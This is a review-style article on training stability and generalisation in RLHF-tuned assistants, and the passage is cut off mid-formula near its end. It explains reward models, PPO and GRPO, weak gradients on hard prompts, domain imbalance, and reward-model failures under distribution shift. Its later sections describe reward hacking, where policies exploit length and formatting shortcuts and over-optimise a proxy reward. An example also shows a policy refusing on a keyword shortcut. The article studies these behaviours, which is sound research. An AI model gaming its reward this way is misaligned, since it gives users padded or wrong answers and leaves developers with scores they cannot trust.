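# Training stability and cross-domain generalisation in assistants tuned with human feedback

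## What is expected of a general assistant, and how is it trained with human feedback?

A general AI assistant is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which a developer has tuned to help with whatever a user asks. The classic tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring responses, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. Training stability is whether a training run improves the model steadily or breaks down. Cross-domain generalisation is whether what the model learned from its training tasks carries over to other tasks. A domain here is a kind of task or setting, such as mathematics, summarisation, harmful requests or tool use.

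Four people might use the same assistant on the same day. The first pastes in a news article and asks for a five-sentence summary. The second sends a short function that returns the wrong total and asks where the bug is. The third asks how to build a bomb. The fourth gives the assistant access to a mailbox and a folder of invoices and asks it to find the unpaid ones and write to the customers, which takes perhaps forty steps. The same trained model handles all four requests, and its users expect it to be consistent.

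### Three senses of consistency

"Consistent" can mean at least three things here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

It can mean even quality, with the summary about as good by the standards of summaries as the bug fix is by the standards of bug fixes. Comparing the two requires a common measure, such as the share of responses a competent judge would accept.

It can mean steady conduct. The assistant is as frank about its doubts over the bug as about a gap in the article, and it declines to help with the bomb whether a user asks outright or the request appears in an email halfway through the invoice job. Its tone and answers can still vary from one situation to another.

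And it can mean repeatability: if the user asks again, or asks in slightly different words, an equivalent answer comes back.

An assistant can do well in one of these senses and poorly in another. It might repair 95% of bugs but write acceptable summaries only 60% of the time, and be equally honest about both. Similarly, an assistant that always solves the same nine problems out of ten has the same average as one with a 90% chance of solving each problem. The first is repeatable, but asking again is worthwhile only with the second. Evidence about one sense is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

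### The expectation as stated policy

The current ambition to have one model for every request goes back to the end of 2021. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, which now makes the assistant Claude, studied an assistant meant to help with any text-based task. They wanted it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness meant attempting the task concisely and asking for missing details. Honesty included calibration, so that claims made with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. Harmlessness included politely refusing to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb, and ideally recognising disguised versions of the same requests. Their methodological reason for wanting a general assistant was that a system that accepts any text can fail in countless ways, and researchers can see the full range of failures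 only if they can probe it in any way they like.

In early work, they steered their models with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Because this involved only prompting, it isn't evidence about RLHF, but it did suggest that good conduct might generalise beyond the examples used to instil it. The group was more cautious a few months later, when it applied RLHF to such an assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers acknowledged that they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" of their models. They also worried that their techniques might align a model only on the surface, and that harmful tendencies could still emerge in subtler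 contexts.

Anthropic has since made consistency part of its published policy. In January 2026 the company released a new constitution for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), a long description of the character and values it wants the model to have, which it also uses in training. The constitution says that these should stay fundamentally stable across creative writing, philosophy, technical problems and difficult emotional conversations, while the tone may adapt. This is close to a definition of steady conduct, but it doesn't promise even quality across those tasks. The constitution also says that Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. All testing depends on this, because if conduct shifted under observation, a developer's tests would not measure how the model normally behaves.

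The constitution also rests on a view about how training generalises. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson argued that models need to generalise from broad principles, rather than follow mechanical rules, to show good judgment in novel situations. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule that tells the model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude had to follow this rule even when it did not serve the person, it might learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people. The example is hypothetical, but the concern that training one behaviour can change others is serious.

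OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its description of intended model behaviour, on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI now organises the Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them, care, includes "doing work people can rely on". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a new rule that resembles Anthropic's on testing. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new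 examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Neither company claims to have met its own standard. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI says the Spec describes behaviour it is working toward. The documents are therefore good evidence of what developers expect, but they aren't evidence of how the models behave.

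In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed a growing expectation that universal assistants perform consistently across domains. They took generalisation to mean consistent performance in both seen and unseen situations.

### How far current models fall short

The best recent figures on repeatability come from a Google benchmark. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related questions.

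The researchers' single-try score is ordinary accuracy. On a more forgiving score, a model gets credit if at least one of four attempts succeeds. On a stricter one, it gets credit only if it is right across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on the forgiving score, so the questions were within their ability. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

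A user who needs to rely on a model would want to know how consistently it answers the same question correctly, which a single-try average cannot show. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If its errors are random, the probability that it answers a question correctly on all four of four attempts is 0.97⁴, or about 88%. If it always gets the same 3% of questions wrong and the rest right, that probability is 97% for a randomly chosen question.

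The gap was far wider among lower-ranked models. Across 12 representative models, the forgiving score ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The models were therefore nearly indistinguishable in what they could do at least once, but differed widely in how reliably they did it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text and symbolic tasks.

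Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models on a test panel had failed it at least once in four attempts. The benchmark is therefore a collection of known weak spots, and its scores do not estimate how often an assistant fails in ordinary use. It contains no multi-step work with tools, like the invoice job, and does not test conduct such as refusals. The scores also do not show whether human-feedback training produces this unevenness, reduces it, or leaves it roughly where earlier training put it. Answering that requires looking at what the training does.

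### The training pipeline

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but a good continuation of a text isn't necessarily a helpful answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem an objective mismatch, because pretraining rewards the model for capturing the statistics of language, whereas the user has a specific goal. For many tasks, developers can't train the model directly on that goal because nobody can write it down. The paper gives the example of humour, since there is no formula for whether a response is funny.

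The developer first collects examples of good responses and trains the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the examples include good summaries, the model learns to produce similar ones without anyone having to define what makes a summary good. Reinforcement learning then starts from the SFT model. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, from which the trained model should not differ too much.

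**Human comparisons.** The SFT model receives a prompt, x, and generates two responses. A human labeller picks the better one. Repeating this over many prompts produces a dataset of choices, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

**The reward model.** The developer then trains a model to predict those choices. In the set-up that Zheng and colleagues describe, the reward model often begins as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that people prefer response A to response B:

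P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. If A scores 1 higher, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 higher, 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. When A scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The loss is largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice.

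Both responses in each comparison answer the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the reward of every response to a coding prompt would not change any predicted preference. The comparisons therefore do not fix a common zero point for code and summaries. A model that averages a reward of 2.1 on code and 1.4 on summaries is not necessarily better at code.

As Chaudhari and colleagues explain, the approach also assumes that a numerical score can express what users want and that a trained model can approximate that score. The second assumption holds best for responses like the ones labellers compared.

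The last stage is reinforcement learning. Here the language model is called the policy, because it assigns a probability to every response it could give. Given a prompt, the policy samples a response, called a rollout, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then makes the tokens of good responses more likely and those of bad ones less likely. In classic RLHF that algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO uses another model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, and a response counts as good if it scores above that estimate. PPO also limits how far any single update can move the policy.

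The quantity that the policy maximises is the reward minus a penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a given prompt, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over responses the policy produces. The coefficient η sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, small changes to many tokens add up. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely than under the reference model, the logarithm is 100 × ln 1.05, or about 4.9. With η at 0.1, a response with a reward of 2 would then contribute about 1.5 after the penalty. The penalty helps keep responses varied and keeps the policy near text that the reward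 model can score reliably.

The algorithm maximises the average of this total over all training prompts, so a policy that earns 1 on every prompt scores the same as one that earns 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half. The objective has no term for consistent quality across prompts, which users and developers say they expect.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Many recent experiments keep reinforcement learning but replace the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and instead samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others. If three of eight responses pass the check,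 the average reward is 0.375, so a passing response is 0.625 above average and a failing one 0.375 below. GRPO usually then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which gives about +1.29 and −0.77. These figures set the direction and strength of the update.

GRPO and RLVR are often used together, but they are separate choices. GRPO can also use scores from a reward model, and PPO can use an automatic check.

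Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on stability and transfer comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because its experiments are easier to run and interpret. An automatic check takes few resources to run and gives the same result each time, and researchers can generate millions of rollouts without hiring labellers. If a model trained on human preferences gets worse, the fault may lie with the policy or with the learned reward, and finding out which takes extra work. A known correct answer removes most of that doubt, although a policy can still exploit a badly written test.

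Automatic checks cover only some of an assistant's tasks. Of the four requests above, the bug suits an automatic check well and the invoice job does in part, since a program can confirm that the right customers received an email but will struggle to judge whether it was tactful. The summary and the refusal call for judgement. Askell and colleagues found a related divide in 2021, when learning from preferences beat plain imitation on tasks where answers can be ranked from better to worse, such as summaries, but made little difference on pass-or-fail tasks such as code correctness. An RLVR result is therefore direct evidence about how a policy behaves under reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about an assistant whose reward comes from people's preferences.

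### Stability and generalisation are different properties

A training run is stable if it proceeds without breaking down. A breakdown can be sudden or gradual, and its signs are falling reward, degenerate text such as endless repetition, and exploding gradients, where the computed adjustments to the model grow out of control. An engineer can watch for all of these during the run, using only the training prompts.

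Measuring generalisation requires two sets of prompts. In-distribution prompts come from the same source and are of the same kind as the training data, though the model need not have seen them before. Out-of-distribution prompts differ from the training data in source or kind. The generalisation gap is in-distribution performance minus out-of-distribution performance. For example, a model trained to summarise news might produce acceptable summaries for 82% of new articles and 70% of court rulings, a gap of 12 percentage points.

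The 12-point gap is hard to interpret on its own. Court rulings may be harder to summarise, in which case part of the gap is unrelated to training. A comparison with the SFT model on the same two sets would help to isolate the rest. A small gap can also come from a model that is equally poor on both sets.

General assistants routinely receive out-of-distribution prompts. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that every conceivable prompt is a possible starting point, so the model must generalise widely, and that the people who judge the finished model may differ from those whose choices trained the reward model. Reinforcement learning adds another complication because the policy learns from responses it generates. Zheng and colleagues note that the data therefore keep shifting as the policy changes. Training can drift out of distribution even when the list of prompts is fixed.

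A stable training run does not guarantee that the assistant will generalise. Suppose that every dangerous request in the training set contains the word "bomb", and that no harmless one does. A policy can earn full reward by refusing whenever the word occurs. The reward curve rises smoothly and the text stays fluent, so the engineer sees nothing wrong. But the assistant then refuses a historian who asks about bomb damage in wartime London, and helps someone who describes an explosive device without using the word. Conversely, a run may collapse on its last day even though a copy of the model saved a week earlier generalises well.

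Unstable training and poor generalisation may share a cause. Zheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to exploit shortcuts to high reward and neglect challenging prompts, and that this makes training less stable and worsens the model's performance on new data.

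## Why does maximising average reward neglect difficult prompts?

Zheng and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning neglects challenging prompts could be true for two reasons. A policy that performs unevenly across prompts may have the highest average reward, so even perfect training would produce it. Alternatively, a more even policy may have the higher average, but training doesn't reach it because difficult prompts provide almost no learning signal. Longer training can help only in the second case, because in the first the objective itself favours uneven results.

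### How an uneven policy wins on average

Suppose that 80% of the training prompts are easy and 20% are hard. Policy 1 earns a reward of 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.2 on hard ones, while policy 2 earns 0.8 and 0.5. Their averages are:

policy 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

policy 2: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

Maximising average reward therefore favours policy 1, even though policy 2 is much better on hard prompts and only a little worse on easy ones.

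This result depends on the mix of prompts. Policy 2 gains 0.3 on each hard prompt and loses 0.1 on each easy one, so it would have the higher average if hard prompts made up more than a quarter of the training set. Whoever assembles the prompts decides how much the hard ones count, perhaps without meaning to. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that sampling uniformly from such a mix concentrates learning on an "easy core" while errors persist among the hard problems.

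Equal numbers of prompts per domain do not solve the problem, and a high average can still hide poor results in some domains. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) used automatic checks to train a model on equal proportions of three kinds of puzzle. Under ordinary GRPO, the model did well on Countdown, an arithmetic game, but lagged on logic puzzles and on ARC, where the task is to find the rule behind a few examples.

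However, the objective alone doesn't explain the neglect. A policy that scored 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.5 on hard ones would average 0.82 and beat both policies above. Maximising the average sacrifices hard prompts only if improving on them lowers reward on easy ones, for instance because the model is too small to do both well. Where there is no such conflict, we still need to explain why training fails to find the better policy.

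### Why rare success gives a weak signal

Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward between responses to determine which to make more likely. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 or 0, and a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, sets the policy's success rate on a prompt to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The expected reward is p, and its gradient, the rate at which it rises as θ increases, is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p = 0.02, so the gradient is about 13 times as large for the prompt with even odds as for the difficult one. The gradient is just as small at p = 0.98, but there the success rate has little room to improve.

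*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proves a general version of this result. For any one prompt, the expected gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth, this bound falls to a quarter. The standard deviation is taken over responses the policy would produce, and the bound doesn't depend on the average reward. A policy that reliably gives mediocre responses to a prompt therefore gets as little signal as one that reliably gives excellent responses. PPO has the same problem. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't remove it, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves the imbalance between prompts.

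The researchers then trained two small language models on seven text-generation datasets. The rewards were task metrics or learned classifiers, not human preferences. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward, with almost no variation in reward between responses. NarrativeQA, for example, asks questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often just continued the passage, so nearly all its responses scored badly. On that dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and how much training changed its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT.

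Razin and colleagues tested whether the models failed only because they never sampled a good response. They built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient over every possible answer, which removed the need for sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs with little initial variation, whereas SFT quickly reached the maximum.

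A short SFT stage was the most effective remedy tested. It raised the reward that reinforcement learning reached on NarrativeQA's training prompts from 0.101 to 0.537, while higher learning rates and more random sampling did not help. SFT on 1% of the examples, with 40% of the usual steps, still led to 96% of the reward reached after full SFT. The SFT stage in the standard pipeline may therefore protect a domain from neglect if its examples cover that domain.

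### Low variation in a learned reward

When a reward model scores the responses, the training signal also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, the true reward can rise only slowly, however accurately the model ranks them.

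They tested this in an RLHF pipeline, with a strong reward model standing in for human judgement. After putting all rewards on a common scale, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against each of several reward models. One ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.630. The true reward improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. Across the rewards tested, improvement after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

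The researchers deliberately built the perfectly accurate, low-variance model, which pulls the correlation down, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Over longer runs, the true reward under less accurate models also levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

In RLHF, a prompt can provide little training signal even when the policy sometimes answers it well. If an assistant writes both tactful and curt payment reminders, and the reward model scores them 1.4 and 1.3, the policy will learn little about tact from that prompt. A prompt whose good and bad responses score 2 and −1 will have far more influence.

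### Silent groups in GRPO

Because GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt, a prompt contributes no gradient when all its rollouts get the same reward. With eight rollouts and a pass-or-fail reward, the probability of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is the policy's chance of passing. It is under 1% at p = 0.5, 66% at p = 0.95 and 85% at p = 0.02. The missing gradient does little harm at p = 0.95, where the policy has nearly mastered the prompt, but at p = 0.02 it means that a prompt the policy almost always fails has no influence on most updates.

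*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model's success rates over 64 attempts at each. On average, 44% of the problems would be silent with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. The problem is worse in harder collections. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model produced a correct rollout for fewer than half the problems in one widely used set, even with 32 attempts at each.

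GRPO partly offsets the weak signal from difficult prompts by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that with very large groups, this changes the average strength of a prompt's update from p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate, to the square root of that quantity. The update for a prompt with a 50% success rate is then about 3.6 times as strong as for one with a 2% success rate, down from about 13 times. With only eight rollouts, their exact formula gives a ratio of about 9, because most groups for the 2% prompt still contain no successes and so produce no update.

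In their simulated training run, the hardest quarter of prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated prompt had its own logit, so learning one could not help or hurt another, whereas in a language model it can.

The division also leaves a bias in the groups that do provide a signal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that GRPO underestimates the value of correct responses to difficult prompts. At p = 0.02, a correct response is 7 standard deviations above the true average. But if one of eight rollouts is correct, the group's own average is 0.125, and the response is only 2.65 standard deviations above it. GRPO therefore gives too little weight to the rare successes that the policy most needs to learn from.

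### How one domain comes to dominate a batch

The same imbalance can arise between domains. If code responses earn between 0 and 10 points and summaries between 0 and 1, the gradients for code will be ten times as large, other things being equal. *ReCal* (2026) studies how to train a system that chooses which language model should handle a request. It notes that when datasets differ in reward size and variance, some can dominate training in this way, and it normalises within each dataset to correct this. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) recommends rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1 where possible.

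Normalising rewards per prompt, as GRPO does, removes differences between prompts in zero point and scale, but if every response to a prompt gets the same reward, there are no differences to enlarge. With a learned reward, dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise, so a pair of responses scored 1.30 and 1.31 ends up as far apart as a pair scored 0 and 3.

The proportion of silent groups also differs between domains. Ramesh and colleagues found a much higher rate on ARC than on the logic puzzles. Suppose two domains each supply 100 prompts, and 80% are silent in the first domain and 20% in the second. Only 20 prompts from the first domain and 80 from the second then contribute gradients, although the batch looks balanced. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent prompts and draws replacements. Unless DAPO also controls each domain's share, about four-fifths of the refilled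 batch will still come from the second domain.

Normalising per domain partly fixes this. The many zeros in the first domain lower its overall standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the domain's nonzero signals. In this example, the second domain's total weight falls from four times to twice the first's. A domain in which no prompt produces a signal still contributes nothing.

Tasks with comparable rewards can still have gradients of different sizes. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) sampled tasks equally, scored answers with automatic checks and normalised rewards with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient was up to 15 times as large for code as for a set of mathematics problems, or nearly 4 times without squaring. In a separate mix of mathematics tasks, basic arithmetic had squared gradients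 up to 33 times as large as those of the other tasks. Yet code had some of the smallest learning gains in its mix, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of its run. Neither reward levels nor response lengths explained the differences in gradient size. Sampling more from tasks with large gradients lowered average accuracy across the four-domain mix from 62.0% to 60.5%.

It is less clear how much these imbalances hurt the finished model. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference in performance between normalising per prompt, normalising across a small batch and not normalising. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, favours subtracting each prompt's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Dividing everything by the same number can make updates steadier,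 but it does not remove differences in scale between domains.

Training reward can also make mixed training look worse than it is. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, compared single-domain runs with a mixture that combined automatic checks and a language model's judgements. The mixture earned less training reward in every domain but performed about as well or better on later tests. Evidence that a domain is neglected therefore has to come from test performance in that domain, not from its gradient size or training reward.

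### Should easy prompts come first?

One defence of the standard method is that easy prompts teach skills that hard ones require, so it makes sense to learn them first. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that moving from easy to hard tasks improved reasoning, and proved that it can require fewer samples in total when the stages are well chosen. But they also found that the model overfitted to the easy tasks unless these were phased out.

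The single-logit example shows how learning easy prompts first can lead to lasting neglect of hard ones. If training follows the exact gradient, raising a success rate from 2% to 50% takes about nine times as long as raising it from 20% to 50%, and starting from 0.2% takes about nine times as long again. Every prompt improves eventually, but the developer may stop training before the hard ones do. To tell whether the neglect is temporary in a given run, developers can check whether performance on hard prompts starts to climb once the easy ones are nearly solved, while there is still training time left.

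Whether maximising average reward neglects difficult prompts depends partly on whether the training data includes prompts of intermediate difficulty. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models with GRPO to multiply numbers of various lengths. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers scored zero for all 1,000 steps. When trained on every length from three to nine digits, the model learned them roughly in order and made some progress even on the longest. When trained on only three, six and nine digits, it never scored above zero on the longest. According to the theory behind these experiments, a wide gap in difficulty delays learning for a very long time but doesn't prevent it permanently, so a model with a fixed training budget may still fail to learn the hardest problems.

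Training on easy prompts can also limit progress on hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard mathematics problems, none of which it had solved in 128 attempts. Adding 256 easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the share of hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts then levelled off lower than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, progress on the hard problem slowed much more when the easy problem was unrelated than when it was closely related.

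One proposed explanation for the neglect of difficult prompts is ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (2019) describes in earlier reinforcement learning systems. A policy learns from its own attempts, so it improves fastest where it already earns reward, and those improvements change parameters that other tasks share. Showing the model the start of a human-written solution to a hard problem, so that it sometimes succeeded, worked better than adding easy problems.

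Training only on the hardest prompts doesn't always work either. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports the largest gains from the hardest examples, because they kept producing a mix of successes and failures for longest. But in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training only on hard problems lowered average scores by between 1.07 and 11.24 points across three models, and problems of medium difficulty worked best. The results probably differ because the papers count different problems as hard. A policy can learn from problems it solves occasionally, but not from ones it never solves. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) is consistent with this explanation, since moving from medium to moderately harder problems during training improved results in all three repetitions, while moving on to still harder ones made them worse.

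## What goes wrong when the reward model is used outside the data it learned from?

A policy can be no better than the reward it maximises, even if it learns equally well from easy and hard prompts. In RLHF, that reward comes from a model trained on a limited set of human comparisons, and during policy training this model has to score unfamiliar prompts and responses. The prompts are unfamiliar when the developer trains the policy on tasks that the comparisons did not cover, such as summarising court rulings when labellers only compared summaries of news. Even if the prompts stay the same, the responses become unfamiliar because each update to the policy can move them further from those the labellers saw.

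The drift in responses is the more dangerous of the two because the policy becomes more likely to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that it scores highly by mistake. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one response in a thousand. This hardly matters for a single random response. But if an algorithm samples 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is overrated, and the algorithm will probably keep an overrated one.

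### Accuracy under the two shifts

An early experiment measured the effects of shifts in prompts and responses separately. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. In English, the model agreed with people's choice of summary 72.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Translating only the prompts lowered this to 70.3%, only the summaries to 65.7%, and both to 64.4%.

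The reward model also became overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points when only the responses were in another language. The researchers also garbled the English text by inserting, deleting and replacing words. When the responses were mildly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and confidence fell as far only when the text was badly damaged. A reward model may therefore be most misleading on responses that are only slightly unfamiliar. However, the experiments covered one small model on one task, and translation is a crude substitute for the way a policy drifts.

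In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar sensitivity in PPO training. They trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they came from the same model family as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. When either condition failed, the policy did significantly worse on later tests, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Developers therefore can't assume that the top reward model on a leaderboard will suit their own policy.

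### Scores by domain

Reward models are also much better in some domains than in others. In most RewardBench 2 questions, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The leading model when Malik and colleagues published, Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters), scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety (when to refuse and when to help). It scored 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, did better on mathematics (89.8%) but worse at recognising on-topic answers (80.5%).

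A reward model's score in a domain also depends heavily on the benchmark. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement. On code, the model scored 95.0% on the original RewardBench but only 60.6% on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50% on both. On safety, it scored higher on RM-Bench (92.0%) than on RewardBench (84.1%). Whether the model appears stronger on code or safety therefore depends on which benchmark a developer uses.

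RM-Bench is difficult partly because it separates correctness from style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,327 prompts, with code and mathematics answers that were verified automatically. Some prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the correct response is to help. In the hardest pairs, the wrong response is presented more elaborately than the right one. *RM-Bench* (2024), which introduced the test, reports that one of the best reward models of the time picked the right response in only 28.4% of the hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% of the hard code pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so on such pairs this reward model would push a policy towards well-presented wrong answers.

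Reward models can fail on small changes to familiar examples too. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edits RewardBench examples in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or renaming the variables in a program. None of these edits should change which response is better. In the original mathematics examples, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. It had evidently learned to recognise the format as well as the mathematics. Of seven conventional reward models, the one that did best on the original examples lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

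### Length as a shortcut

A reward model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that merely accompanies quality in its training data. Response length is the classic example. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so labellers often prefer them, and a reward model can predict many of the labellers' choices by favouring length.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They ran PPO on three datasets, with preferences from human labellers for general questions (WebGPT), from upvotes for technical questions (Stack), and from a language model for conversations (RLCD). The average response length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers then sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after PPO within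 each band. With length held roughly constant in this way, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

In a further experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, judges preferred the resulting policy's responses to the SFT model's 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length reward did slightly better than the learned one. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses on WebGPT gave even longer answers and won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

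Simple corrections for length had mixed results. Tripling the KL penalty or deducting reward for length made responses shorter in some settings, but never as short as the SFT model's. On WebGPT, balancing the comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often removed the correlation between reward and length, but also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

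Later work shows that correcting for length does not solve the wider problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Even with a length correction, quality fell as training went on, and the correction may have made the fall worse. Smaller models relied more on length. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A single score compresses many qualities into one number, and optimisation amplifies whichever features raise that number most easily. If that is right, blocking one shortcut will not stop the policy from learning another.

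### Over-optimisation

As the policy keeps exploiting errors like these, its measured reward continues to rise while real quality levels off and then falls, a pattern called over-optimisation. Tracking it with human raters would require new judgements at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on most of these, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure true quality.

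They found that the gold reward follows a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning with PPO, the change in gold reward is approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

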